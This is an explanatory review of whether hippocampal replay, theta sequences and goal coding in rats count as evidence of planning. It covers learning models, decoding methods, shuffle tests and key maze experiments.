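# Hippocampal replay, preplay and prefrontal goal coding as evidence of planning

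## What planning means and which brain signals are taken as signs of it

The hippocampus is a structure deep in the mammalian brain that animals need for memory and for finding their way. When a rat rests or pauses in a maze, cells in its hippocampus sometimes fire in a sequence that traces a path through the maze, many times faster than the rat could run it. The path may be one the rat has just taken or one it is about to take. Neuroscientists have disagreed for some twenty years about whether these sequences are part of how the rat decides where to go.

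Planning means choosing an action by representing possible future states and their outcomes before acting. Suppose a rat runs up the stem of a T-shaped maze, pauses at the junction and then takes the right arm, where there is food. The rat planned if, during the pause, its brain represented what lay down the arms and this representation caused it to turn right. The turn alone is poor evidence of planning, because several simpler processes can produce the same turn.

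### Other ways to turn right

One of them is habit. After enough successful runs, the sight of the junction may trigger a right turn directly, without any representation of the food.

A slightly richer process keeps a value for each place or action, a running estimate of how much reward tends to follow. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, set out the standard account of how an animal could learn such values, which goes by the name of temporal-difference learning. After each step from a place s to the next place s′, the learner computes an error:

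δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here R is the reward at that step, V is the stored value of a place, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner then shifts V(s) a little in the direction of the error. Over many runs, value spreads back from the food to the junction, leaving the rat with useful stored values but no record of the reasons for them. Choice based on stored values or habits is called model-free, while choice that uses knowledge of what leads to what is called model-based.

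Motor preparation is another confound. The brain readies the muscles before any turn, and this activity predicts the turn very well regardless of how the rat made its choice. A neuron that fires before right turns may therefore be unrelated to the food or the arm.

The process hardest to tell from planning is the successor representation, a learned map of which states tend to follow which. For each place s it holds M(s, s′), the number of future visits to s′ that the animal can expect if it starts from s and behaves as usual, with each visit discounted by γ for every step of delay. The value of a place is then a sum over all the places that may follow:

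V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

An animal with such a map knows something about the future, but it looks this up as a stored total and never steps through the future itself. Storing the map for a maze with S places takes a table of S² entries, but evaluating a place then takes a single round of multiplying and adding.

A small maze shows how these processes differ. Six places, numbered 1 to 6, lie along a ring-shaped corridor that starts and ends at a junction. A rat passes them in ascending order if it turns right at the junction and in descending order if it turns left. The corridor is too narrow to turn round in, and every run goes all the way back to the junction. The rat first explores the ring in both directions without food. Then the experimenter puts food at 3, which is three steps away by the right turn and four by the left. Suppose the food has a value of 16 and each step of delay halves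 that value. The right turn is then worth 16/8 = 2 and the left turn 16/16 = 1, and the rat learns to go right.

Now the experimenter moves the food to 4. She carries the rat to 4 a few times and lets it eat, then carries it to 3, where it finds nothing. She never lets it run to either place from the junction. On the next proper run, left is the better turn. A rat with a habit goes right. So does a rat with stored values, because its values at the junction are still 2 for right and 1 for left, and only new runs would correct them. A rat using the successor representation goes left, because its table already contains the expected visits to 4, and multiplying them by the new reward gives values of 1 for right and 2 for left. A planning rat also goes left.

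Blocking the path gives a different result. With the food back at 3 and the rat used to going right again, the experimenter shuts a door between 2 and 3 and places the rat at 2, where it discovers the block. On the next run, the rats with a habit or with stored values turn right, as before. This time the rat with a successor representation also turns right. It has updated its expectations for place 2 but not for the junction, where it still expects a right turn to lead to place 3. A planning rat combines single steps (junction to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to a shut door), finds that the right turn is worth nothing, and goes left. Motor preparation would accompany either turn, so neither test provides evidence about it.

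Russek and colleagues simulated both tests in larger grid mazes and got the same pattern. No setting of the learning rate or other parameters allowed a model that failed a test to pass it. They also built a variant that computes the successor representation at the moment of choice from the single steps it has learned. This variant passes both tests but is still not a full planner, because it assumes that the animal will behave further along the path as it has in the past. It therefore does not account for a large new reward placed behind a turn that the animal has learned never to take.

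Most experiments taken as evidence of model-based choice in animals or people change a reward and leave the paths alone, as Russek and colleagues point out, so a successor representation could account for many of them. People do have trouble when the transitions change and the rewards do not, according to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*. An animal may also use more than one method. Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, gave rats two choices in a row on each trial and found that a mixture of model-based and model-free control fitted the rats' behaviour better than either alone. Enough replay of past steps during rest can also update even plain stored values, so a rat can adapt to a change in rewards or transitions without planning at the junction.

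### Tolman's map and the pause at the junction

The idea that a rat knows the layout of its maze, and not just a set of responses, comes from the American psychologist Edward Tolman. He proposed that the animal learns a cognitive map, an internal representation of places and the relations between them, which lets it predict where an action will lead even on a route it has never used. Many psychologists of his day held that learning only strengthens links between stimuli and responses. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* reports that their favourite analogy was a telephone switchboard connecting incoming sensory signals to outgoing movements.

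Tolman's most famous demonstration has not held up well. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked that path and offered 18 new ones that fanned out from a central platform. Of 53 rats, 19 chose the path that led almost straight to where the food had been, and nine chose the next most popular path. But the only light in the room was a lamp behind the food, so a rat could have reached the right spot by heading for the lamp. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) reviewed 47 experiments from 13 publications, including the original. Animals took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments, and in 32% they preferred paths next to the old route. Later studies also seldom found animals steering by the lamp, so there is still no good explanation for what Tolman's rats did. Duvelle and Grieves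 conclude that the experiment on its own is a poor demonstration of map-based navigation. This does not weaken the other evidence for cognitive maps, including the older experiments in which rats took detours.

Tolman also observed that before choosing an arm at a difficult junction, a rat often stops and turns its head towards one arm and then the other, sometimes several times. He and Karl Muenzinger both described this behaviour in the 1930s and called it vicarious trial and error. Tolman interpreted it as the rat sampling the outcome of each option without walking to it.

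The timing of the looking back and forth is consistent with planning. In the course that Tolman described, which *The hippocampus and exploration* summarises, a rat new to a task chooses more or less at random and does not look back and forth. It then does so often while its performance improves, and stops once performance reaches its ceiling. One would expect much the same if the rat planned while it was learning and then relied on habit. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that rats with damage to the hippocampus chose less accurately in a task where the location of the food kept changing, and looked back and forth less before they had found it. But a rat might also look around to take in the room, or because two habits conflict, and *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors* describes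 the behaviour as related to deliberation but not necessarily identical with it.

### Place cells and theta sequences

Recordings from the hippocampus give a closer view of the pause. A place cell is a hippocampal neuron that fires mainly when the animal is in one region of its surroundings, the cell's place field. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky first reported place cells in 1971, and O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel later argued that the hippocampus holds the cognitive map that Tolman had inferred from behaviour. *The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026) describes place cells as the first evidence of how a brain could implement such a map. Experimenters who record many place cells at once can estimate which position their firing represents, which is called decoding. When the decoded position differs from the animal's actual position, the activity is a remote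 representation. Remote representations matter for the study of planning because a rat that considers the right arm from the junction has to represent a place where it is not.

These hippocampal signals come in two main forms, and which one appears depends largely on whether the animal is moving. While a rat runs, the electrical activity of its hippocampus rises and falls 7 to 12 times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026) explain in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* how this rhythm orders the firing of place cells. A place cell fires late in the theta cycle when the rat enters the cell's place field, and progressively earlier as the rat crosses the field. In each cycle, therefore, the cells whose fields the rat is about to leave fire first, and those whose fields it has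 just entered fire last. This order produces a theta sequence, in which the represented position sweeps from the rat to a point some way ahead of it within about 120 milliseconds.

At a junction, theta sweeps run into one arm and then the other. This is weak evidence that the rat is weighing up the arms, because sweeps also alternate between left and right where it has no such choice. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) recorded hundreds of cells at a time and found the alternation while rats foraged in an open box. Sweeps in the hippocampus were about 27 centimetres long on average and pointed about 20 degrees to the left or right of the rat's head direction, usually switching sides from one theta cycle to the next. Some ran into places that the rat had never visited and could not reach. Nakano and colleagues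 found the alternation even at corners where the rat could go only one way.

### Ripples and replay

When a rat stops moving, and especially when it enters non-REM sleep, the hippocampus switches to another pattern, a brief high-frequency burst called a sharp-wave ripple. According to Liu, Henin and colleagues (2022), in *A consensus statement on detection of hippocampal sharp wave ripples*, the ripple begins when cells in the part of the hippocampus called CA3 fire together. Their firing produces a large, slow deflection in the electrical signal from the neighbouring part, CA1. It also makes excitatory and inhibitory cells there act against each other, which produces an oscillation of 110 to 180 cycles a second in rodents. *Disorganization of Oscillatory Activity in Animal Models of Schizophrenia* gives a typical length of 40 to 100 milliseconds. These figures call for some caution because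 each laboratory sets its own threshold for what counts as a ripple, and Liu and colleagues found that reported rates differed a hundredfold.

During many ripples, place cells fire in an order that traces a path. Replay is a fast sequence of this kind that follows a path through a known environment, and it occurs mostly at rest. If a rat has run along a track past the fields of cells A, B, C and D, forward replay is a burst in the order A, B, C, D, and reverse replay runs D, C, B, A. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, report that replay is about twenty times as fast as the animal's own movement, so a path that takes four seconds to run takes a fifth of a second to replay. Using a detection method that ignored ripples, they also found that about 20% of replays in resting rats came with neither a ripple nor a general burst of firing.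 Replay and ripples are therefore separate, although some of the older literature uses the two words almost interchangeably, and an experiment that blocks ripples may leave part of the replay intact.

Researchers first found replay in sleep. Pavlides and Winson in 1989, and Wilson and McNaughton in 1994, reported that place cells active during exploration became active again in the sleep that followed. Wilson and McNaughton found that cells which had fired together tended to do so again, and in 2002 Lee and Wilson showed that whole sequences recurred in order. The natural interpretation was memory consolidation, the gradual transfer of memories from the hippocampus to more lasting storage, and planning was rarely considered until researchers recorded replay in waking animals. Foster and Wilson reported reverse replay in 2006 in rats that had paused after a run, and a year later Diba and Buzsáki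 saw forward replay before runs and reverse replay after them. Forward replay just before a run looks much like a preview. Both directions have since been found at both times, as Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry (2017) note in *Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch in the Content of Awake Hippocampal Replay*. Some groups have also reported preplay, a sequence that matches a path the animal has never taken.

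Nearly all of this evidence comes from rats and mice, and some of the details may be specific to rodents. In *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats*, Forli, Fan and colleagues (2025) recorded replays with a median duration of 358 milliseconds. Replays of 11-metre flights lasted about as long as replays of 6-metre flights. During flight, the bats' hippocampus also produced forward sweeps in time with their wingbeats, without a continuous theta rhythm.

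### Prefrontal cortex and artificial networks

The other brain region at issue is the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. Animals rely on it to keep rules and goals in mind when nothing in view reminds them, and it exchanges signals with the hippocampus. Neuroscientists look there for goal coding, which is activity that identifies the destination or later steps of behaviour separately from the animal's current position and movement. This activity need not represent the route. The hippocampus itself has neurons, called splitter cells, that fire differently on the stem of a T-maze depending on which way the rat will turn at the top or which way it came from. Their firing can therefore predict the turn without representing anything beyond it. Nalluru and colleagues take these cells as a sign that the hippocampus represents more than the animal can currently sense.

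An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good enough. In a recurrent network, some connections loop back, so activity at one moment affects activity at the next, and the network can run through a series of states without new input. This lets the network produce a rollout, a sequence of actions and states that it simulates before acting.

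A network can predict many steps ahead without comparing actions. Russek and colleagues describe a recurrent network with one unit for each place, in which the strength of each connection is the discounted probability of moving from one place to the next. When the unit for the junction is switched on, activity spreads to the places one step away, then to those two steps away, and so on. Summed over time, this activity equals the junction's row in the successor representation. The prediction averages over everything the animal usually does.

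### What could show that the rat planned

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether the rat at the junction is planning. The most common is neural activity that matches the rat's next move, as when place cells represent the right arm during the pause and the rat then goes right. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues found something close to this on a Z-shaped track. Just before rats left a corner, replay favoured nearby stretches of track and the current direction of travel. This bias was missing before wrong turns, and the content of replay predicted the errors. However, a match could also arise if the hippocampus simply reflects a choice that another part of the brain has already made, for instance by habit. A rat that compares two arms should also represent the one it rejects, so a planner's sequences need not match its choices closely.

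Another kind of evidence comes from disruption experiments, in which researchers block or interrupt neural activity and measure the effect on learning or choice. Liu and colleagues consider it settled by such work that animals need ripples for memory consolidation and working memory. Results from waking animals are more mixed, and *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* reports a null result. Even a clear impairment doesn't show that the animal lost the ability to plan, because a rat that cannot remember where the food was will choose badly at the junction whether or not it normally plans there.

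The most demanding evidence is a redirected choice after a content-specific manipulation, an intervention that changes which place or goal the brain activity represents and not just whether the activity occurs. Suppose a rat in a maze is about to turn right, the experimenter makes its hippocampus represent the left arm, and the rat goes left. The representation then influenced the choice. If the rat was planning, the effect should also depend on the outcome it expects. Representing the left arm should draw the rat there if it has learned that the arm contains food, but not if it has learned that the arm is empty.

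## How a path is decoded from neural firing

Experimenters decode a resting rat's hippocampal activity using recordings of the same cells from when the rat was running. They first map each cell's place field from the running data, then look for bursts of firing at rest. They convert each burst into a series of positions and test whether the positions form a path. Laboratories make different choices at every step, and these choices greatly affect how much replay they report.

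### From spikes to positions

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded up to 250 cells at once while rats looked for liquid chocolate in a square arena two metres across. They mapped the place fields using only the times when the rat was moving faster than 5 centimetres a second. They split the arena into 2-centimetre squares and, for each cell, divided the number of spikes (single electrical pulses) it fired while the rat was in a square by the time the rat spent there. Smoothing these rates gives fᵢ(x), the firing rate of cell i at place x.

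They then searched the periods when the rat was nearly still for candidate events, which are bursts of firing that might contain a replay. A burst qualified if the combined firing of all cells rose more than three standard deviations above its mean, at least a tenth of the cells took part, and the burst lasted between 50 milliseconds and 2 seconds. Other groups identify candidate events from ripples in the electrical signal.

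To decode an event, Pfeiffer and Foster slid a 20-millisecond window along it in steps of 5 milliseconds. For each window, Bayes' rule gives the probability of every place x, given the spike counts n:

P(x | n) ∝ P(x) × ∏ fᵢ(x)^nᵢ × exp(−T Σ fᵢ(x))

Here nᵢ is the number of spikes from cell i and T is the length of the window in seconds. P(x) is the probability of place x before considering the spikes, which most researchers set equal for all places. The formula holds if the cells fire independently of one another and each spikes at random around its average rate, so that its counts follow a Poisson distribution. The product favours places where the cells that fired usually fire a lot. The exponential lowers the probability of places where the cells as a whole should have fired more than they did.

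Take three cells and the two arms of a T-maze. Cell A fires 20 times a second in the left arm and 5 times a second in the right. Cell B fires at 5 and 20, and cell C at 5 and 10. In one window of 0.02 seconds, B and C fire once each and A is silent. If both arms are equally likely beforehand, their scores are:

Left: 5 × 5 × exp(−0.02 × 30) = 13.7

Right: 20 × 10 × exp(−0.02 × 35) = 99.3

Dividing each score by the total gives the right arm a probability of 88%. One more spike from A would lower that to 64%, so an estimate based on a few spikes is sensitive to each one. Even if no cell fires, the formula gives the left arm a probability of 52%. The probabilities for the places on the map always add up to 100%, even when the rat's hippocampus is representing another room or no place at all.

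The last step is to decide what counts as a path. Pfeiffer and Foster took the most probable position in each window and kept the longest stretch in which successive positions were less than 20 centimetres apart. They accepted the event if this stretch had at least ten steps and ended at least 40 centimetres from where it began. Between 25% and 44% of the candidate events in each session passed, for a total of 2,028. On straight tracks, researchers more often fit a line to the decoded positions or measure how strongly position correlates with time. Some skip the decoding and correlate the order in which cells fire with the order of their place fields.

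### Shuffle tests

With so few spikes in each window, an apparent path can arise by chance. Researchers therefore scramble, or shuffle, the data many times and count how often the scrambled version scores as well as the real one. An event is significant at the usual level if it scores better than 95% of its scrambled versions. A good shuffle removes only the structure being tested, and there are several ways to do this. *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth* (Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the first four in the table and also uses the fifth to measure errors.

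| What the shuffle changes | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|
| Shifts each cell's spikes in time by a different amount | Each cell's place field and most of its firing pattern |
| Shifts each place field along the track by a different amount | The timing of all spikes |
| Shifts the decoded positions in each window by a different amount | The spikes, and the shape of the estimate within each window |
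| Puts the time windows in random order | Which cells fire together, and where their fields are |
| Swaps spike trains between cells | The spike trains themselves, and the set of place fields |

These tests can disagree because place cells tend to fire in bursts. A burst that spans several windows makes neighbouring windows decode to nearby places, whether or not there is a path. Putting the windows in random order breaks up the bursts, so the real data can score higher than the shuffled data merely because it is smoother. Shifting the place fields is a harder test because it leaves the bursts intact.

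Wu and Wei (2026), in *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay*, found that shuffle tests disagreed on recordings of rats asleep before they had run on a track. Path-like stretches lasted longer in the real data than when the time windows were shuffled, but not significantly longer than when place fields were shifted or cells were swapped. A laboratory that used only the window shuffle would have reported preplay, which neither of the other tests supported. Many groups now require more than one test. Forli and colleagues, for instance, kept a bat's replay only if it beat both a position shuffle and a time shuffle on two scores.

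### Measuring errors without a right answer

Nobody knows which events are replay, so nobody can count a detector's mistakes directly. Takigawa and colleagues found two indirect checks, using recordings from five rats that ran on two new tracks and rested before and after.

Researchers tested replay detection methods by swapping the cells' identities and running each method on the scrambled events, where any path it found had to be false. With a 5% threshold, a method should detect paths in 5% of these events, but the actual rate ranged from 2% to 18%, depending on the method. One common method compares the order of spikes with the order of place fields. Its false-positive rate was about 5% when it used one spike per cell and about 17% when it used every spike, because the spikes in a burst are not independent evidence.

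The other check used the second track. If the detector finds a path along track 1, the decoded probability summed over the whole event, ignoring order, should also favour track 1. Replay during pauses on the tracks did well on this measure, and replay in the later rest period did less well but still much better than chance. This is good evidence that the detectors pick out events about the right track, but it doesn't show that they find the right path along it.

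Error rates also change which method looks better. At the nominal 5% threshold, a detector with one shuffle accepted about 50% of candidate events and a detector with two shuffles about 40%. After Takigawa and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that both had a 5% error rate, the one-shuffle detector accepted 32% and the two-shuffle detector 35%. They warn that this adjustment makes the comparison fair but does not correct the faults of any particular method.

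Testing each event more than once makes false positives more likely. An event tested against two tracks, with a 5% error rate for each, has about a 10% chance of matching at least one by accident. A study with two tracks that reports replay in 10% of events may therefore have found only chance matches. Takigawa and colleagues also tested the two halves of each event separately, and halved the significance threshold for those tests to compensate.

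### Decoders with a rule for movement

The formula above treats each window on its own. A state-space decoder adds a rule for how far the represented position can move from one window to the next. Chu, Coulter and colleagues (2025), in *RealtimeDecoder*, give the calculation, which for separate places is:

P(xₖ) = Σ P(xₖ | xₖ₋₁) × P(xₖ₋₁ | spikes up to window k−1)

The decoder spreads out its estimate from the previous window according to the movement rule and uses the result as P(x) for the present window. In the T-maze example, suppose the previous window gave the left arm 90% and the rule allows a 10% chance of switching arms. P(x) is then 82% for the left arm and 18% for the right. The same spikes from B and C now give the right arm 61%, compared with 88% before. If the rule allows only a 1% chance of switching, the right arm gets 47% and the decoder stays with the left. A movement rule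 steadies a noisy estimate, but it can also make the decoded path smoother than the underlying neural activity.

This steadying lets researchers use much shorter time windows. Many of these decoders also use spikes that researchers can't assign to a particular neuron, which older methods threw away. Chu and colleagues' software does both with a typical computing delay of under 50 milliseconds, fast enough to reward a rat for representing a chosen place.

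Denovellis, Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay of experience at real-world speeds*, used 2-millisecond windows and a decoder that could switch between three movement rules during an event: the represented position could stay put, move continuously or jump anywhere. Of 25,844 ripples from ten rats, 86% contained at least a stretch in which the position stayed put or moved smoothly. Fast continuous movement was much rarer, appearing in 19% of the ripples that the decoder could classify and lasting from start to finish in only about 4%. A conventional line fit accepted about 12%.

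In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan* (2021), Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues used a similar decoder in an eight-armed maze and classed about 95% of ripples as spatially continuous. This figure is not comparable with the 25% to 44% that Pfeiffer and Foster reported, because their test required 40 centimetres of travel. A ripple that represents one food port throughout would fail that test but can count as spatially continuous. The movement rule does not seem to explain the high figure, since over 90% of ripples still mapped to a single segment of the maze when Gillespie and colleagues decoded them again without one. That is good evidence that most ripples represent a particular part of the maze, but not that they trace a path through it.

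High percentages also mean little without the matching figures for scrambled data. In one control, Denovellis and colleagues scrambled where the rat had been but kept the short-range structure of the firing. In the two sessions they tested, 71% and 63% of ripples still counted as coherent, compared with 99% and 95% in the real data. Wu and Wei found the same problem with events that seem to stay in one place. These lasted more than 50 milliseconds in 53% of waking ripples, but also in 44% to 56% of scrambled ones, depending on the scrambling method. They estimate that only about 5% of ripples are truly stationary.

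Wu and Wei also object that Denovellis and colleagues set the parameters of their movement rules by hand. One of these is the probability of keeping the same rule from one window to the next, set at 98%. *Dynamical modulation of hippocampal replay through firing rate adaptation* uses the same value. When Denovellis and colleagues varied this probability on a simulated event, they got much the same result. But their rule for continuous movement has no preferred direction, so it may underestimate the speed of a replay that moves steadily in one direction. Wu and Wei fitted speed separately for each event and got an average of 4.7 metres a second for waking events with a clear path, compared with the rats' running speed of about half a metre a second.

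### Event selection and shifting fields

The share of ripples that count as paths depends heavily on how events are selected. In *A large majority of awake hippocampal sharp-wave ripples feature spatial trajectories*, Krause and Drugowitsch (2022) reanalysed Pfeiffer and Foster's recordings. For each of 2,956 ripples, they compared five models of how the represented position changes. Two of the models generate continuous paths. In the other three, the position stays fixed, scatters around one point or jumps at random. The old criteria accepted about 23% of the ripples as paths, and the model comparison accepted about 90%. Stationary events cannot explain this gap, because Krause and Drugowitsch counted them as non-paths. Many of the additional paths were shorter than the old minimum. The best of the five models may still fit poorly, but the path models no longer fit best when Krause and Drugowitsch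 scrambled the cells, which is what should happen if the paths are real.

The choice of events also changed a result about planning. Among the events that met the old criteria, replay resembled the rat's next path before trips to a known goal and, more weakly, before random searches. With all the paths included, replay resembled the next path only before trips to the known goal.

Selecting events by their ripples introduces a different bias. Widloski and Foster, who found replays without ripples, also report that ripples accompany the replay of some places and not others, regardless of where the rat is. A study that selects events this way will therefore overrepresent the places whose replay comes with ripples. Dropping the ripple requirement also has a drawback, at least in data from rest and sleep, where Takigawa and colleagues could not distinguish events with weak ripples from scrambled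 data.

All of these methods assume that a cell has the same place field during a ripple as during running. Fields can shift, for example when the reward moves, and the decoder would then be using an out-of-date map. Gillespie and colleagues tested for this by measuring how well they could decode the position of a running rat on the rewarded arm, and found no systematic change as the rewards accumulated. The same check can't be made during a ripple because there is no true position to compare with the decoded one.

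### Random walk or momentum

The shape of a decoded path may give some idea of what produces it. In a random walk, each step is independent of the last, so the path keeps doubling back and takes four times as long to get twice as far from the start. Steady motion would cover four times the distance in that time. Researchers express this as distance ∝ time^α, where α is 0.5 for a random walk and 1 for steady motion.

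Stella, Baracskay and colleagues (2019), in *Hippocampal reactivation of random trajectories resembling Brownian diffusion*, let four rats chase scattered food in a round arena, then recorded ripples while the rats rested in a separate box. The distance covered by the replayed paths grew with time raised to a power close to 0.5, as in a random walk. The rats' running did not fit a random walk, so the replays were not copies of the paths they had run. Stella and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus can generate paths across any part of a familiar map, including paths the animal has never taken. A planner would need this ability, but generating paths at random does not involve choosing routes to a goal.

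Krause and Drugowitsch found a different result in awake rats during a task. A model with momentum, in which the represented position tends to keep its speed and direction, accounted for 85% of ripples, while a random walk accounted for 5%. The exponent was above 0.5 in every session, even though they decoded the paths with a random-walk rule to avoid building momentum into the result. They suggest that replay may work differently in waking and in sleep.

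Wu and Wei's results make the difference between waking and sleep replay look smaller. On a straight track, they found exponents of 0.89 for waking replay and 0.75 for sleep replay, using only events with a sustained path. When they pooled all sleep ripples, including stationary and disordered ones, the exponent fell to 0.57. A mixture of event types can thus look like a random walk even if few of the individual events are random walks. Such mixing may explain the earlier sleep data, though Stella and colleagues had grouped their events by speed before fitting them, and a straight track leaves less room for wandering than an open arena.

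Even clear momentum would be weak evidence of planning. Wu and Wei point to network models in which cells respond less the longer they fire. This fatigue alone can move activity across the map in sequences that spread faster than a random walk.

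## Sequences that depict a future path before the animal moves

Where a decoded path leads, and when it appears, are better clues to planning than its shape. Neuroscientists who read hippocampal sequences as plans rely on five premises:

1. The sequences represent places ahead of the animal.
2. They occur before the animal chooses where to go.
3. They track its present goal, and change when the goal changes.
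4. They predict the route it then takes.
5. They do so even for routes it has never run.

If all five hold, the sequences can't simply be memories of an earlier run or products of habit, because a rat has no memory of, or habit for, a route it has never run. They could still be a by-product of a choice made elsewhere in the brain, and only experiments that interfere with the activity can determine whether they are.

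Recordings leave little doubt that the sequences can depict a path ahead of the animal. Their timing relative to the animal's decision is harder to establish, because an experimenter can see when a rat sets off but not when it decided to go. The evidence for the other three premises varies with the task.

### A remembered well in an open arena

On a narrow track, a rat has only one or two ways to go, so a forward sequence will often match the next run regardless of what produced the sequence. Pfeiffer and Foster avoided this problem by using an open arena with 36 identical wells in the floor. In each trial, the rat first searched for liquid chocolate in a well that the experimenters had picked at random. After it drank, they refilled a fixed well, called Home, and the rat could return there for more. They filled the wells silently through tubes under the floor, so the rat had to remember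 where Home was. The four rats took shorter paths to Home than to the random wells and got there sooner, which showed that they remembered its location.

Home moved each day to a well that had never served as Home. In each day's first 19 trials, no random well was used twice, so every trip Home combined a new starting point with a new goal. Pfeiffer and Foster recorded each rat on two days. The sequences that met their criteria for a path lasted about a tenth of a second on average, and the longest covered about two metres.

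Sequences tend to start where the rat is, which explains why Home featured strongly while the rat was there. But Home also featured more than other wells when the rat was elsewhere, and those sequences ended at Home more often than in any other part of the arena. When the Home well moved on the second day, the bias moved with it. Familiarity does not explain the bias, because wells where the rats had spent more time than at Home did not feature in the same way. Recent reward does not explain it either, because while a rat was at Home, its sequences rarely represented the random well where it had just drunk, which was never the right place to go next.

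To test whether the sequences predicted the route, Pfeiffer and Foster drew rings around the rat's position and measured the angle between the points where the sequence and the rat's own path crossed each ring. For sequences away from Home, these angles clustered around zero when measured against the path the rat was about to take, and spread much more widely when measured against the path it had just taken. The rats did not tend to face Home or their future path at these moments. The sequences also matched the future path better than they matched the direction the rat was facing, so they did not simply depict whatever lay in front of it.

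The match with the future path is less impressive than it sounds. In an open arena the way Home is roughly a straight line, so any sequence that runs from the rat to Home will resemble the trip that follows. Most of the predictive power may come from the representation of the goal. Pfeiffer and Foster's best evidence against this comes from trips in which a rat left a random well and went somewhere other than Home. The sequences before these trips matched the path the rat took, and Home featured in them less. A fixed bias towards the day's best well would not produce this pattern. The wider claim that replay shows the next path wherever the rat is going is less secure, because once Krause and Drugowitsch included shorter paths, they found a resemblance only before trips to the known goal.

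*The time course and organization of hippocampal replay* (Mallory, Widloski and Foster, 2025), from the same laboratory, reported that replay is governed by self-avoidance, and that after a rat stops, its replays avoid the path it has just taken. This rule would make sequences resemble the future path more than the past path even without foresight, though it would not favor Home over other locations.

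The results held when Pfeiffer and Foster looked only at the first 19 trials, when each combination of start and goal was new. This is good evidence against the idea that the hippocampus only replays stored routes. The rats did know the arena, however, from many days of training, so the sequences joined known places in a new order, as planning would require. IGERT's *Hippocampal Replay Isn't Just Rehearsal*, a note from a US research-training programme, reports similar evidence from a more confined maze, where decoded sequences leave a feeding station and take a shortcut to the other side.

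Pfeiffer and Foster also suggest that such a sequence might help the rat by strengthening the links between each place along the route and its estimated value, or the action to take there. The rat could then use these links one place at a time as it ran. In that case the hippocampus would work out the route in advance, but the rat would follow it using stored values. An experimenter who tested the rat halfway along might find only model-free choice.

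### Routes around moved barriers

In an open arena, researchers cannot tell whether replay follows a route or just points at the goal. Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, distinguished the two by adding barriers. Their arena was 90 centimetres square and had nine wells. Before each session, they placed barriers in six of 12 slots chosen at random, which allows 924 arrangements, and picked a new Home well. The barriers were rows of thin transparent rods, so the rats could see and smell through them but could not pass. Some rats went through more than 90 sessions, nearly all with a different layout.

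The replays went around the barriers. To measure this, Widloski and Foster divided each replay into short steps and scored each step high if it ran parallel to a nearby barrier and low if it ran into one. They then scored the same replays against the other 923 barrier arrangements. In 27 of the 31 sessions with barriers, the true arrangement scored higher than at least 95% of the alternatives. The effect appeared early in a session and reached about 18 centimetres from the barriers. It did not depend on which way the rat was facing, so the rat was probably not just responding to a barrier in view.

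Only about 6% of the candidate events in this experiment qualified as replays, so the selection may have favoured tidy paths. Widloski and Foster therefore also analysed all the candidate events, measuring how long activity took, on average, to shift from representing one place to representing another. The delay rose sharply between places on opposite sides of a barrier, but not across empty slots that could have held one.

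The place fields changed much less than the replays did. Individual cells had a stable field in 58% of comparisons between consecutive sessions, and decoding a session with the place fields from an adjacent session gave largely the same replays. A few replays still crossed barriers, and Widloski and Foster reproduced these in a simulated network that mixed connections from the old and new layouts.

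In the ring-shaped maze described earlier, the planning rat took account of the shut door and the rat with a successor representation did not. Replay that follows the current barriers shows that the hippocampus has up-to-date information about which steps are possible, but not that the rat uses this information to compare routes. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* reproduces the detours with a rule that replay tends to move from one place to another if an animal can easily travel between them. The modellers gave the simulation the locations of the barriers, and its replays then spread along them even though it had no choice to make. The rats also explored each layout during the session, so they had probably run many of the routes before replaying them.

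Widloski and Foster found a trial-by-trial link between replay and behaviour. Replays that began while the rat was drinking at another well were more likely to end at Home than at any other well, and the rat was more likely to visit Home after a replay that ended there. This supports planning more directly than an average over all trials would. But a rat that remembers Home well on a given trial may both replay it and go there, even if the replay doesn't guide the rat.

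Some of these sequences may serve a later trip rather than the next one. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* examined replay while a rat was at Home in a task that alternated between Home and other wells. It found that a cell's firing map later changed at just the places where the cell had fired during replay. On this account, the rat uses a pause at Home to build a map that will help it return from anywhere. The rat is preparing for future behaviour but not choosing anything at the time.

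### When replay shows the last arm instead of the next

Whether replay predicts the next move also depends on what the rat has to remember. Xu, Baracskay and colleagues (2019), in *Assembly responses of hippocampal CA1 place cells predict learned behavior*, recorded from rats in a maze with eight arms around a central platform. Some tasks required reference memory (knowing which arms regularly contain food), while another required only working memory (keeping track of the arms already visited in the current trial). When the rat was at the centre, replay favoured the arm it would visit next in the reference-memory tasks, but the arm it had just left in the working-memory task.

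Both patterns could be useful. A rat that has to avoid the arms it has already emptied needs to know where it has been, and it can choose the next arm by elimination without representing it. The results of Xu and colleagues therefore support the claim that replay depends on the demands of the task. They limit the claim that replay predicts the route, because recordings from the working-memory task alone would suggest that replay represents past paths.

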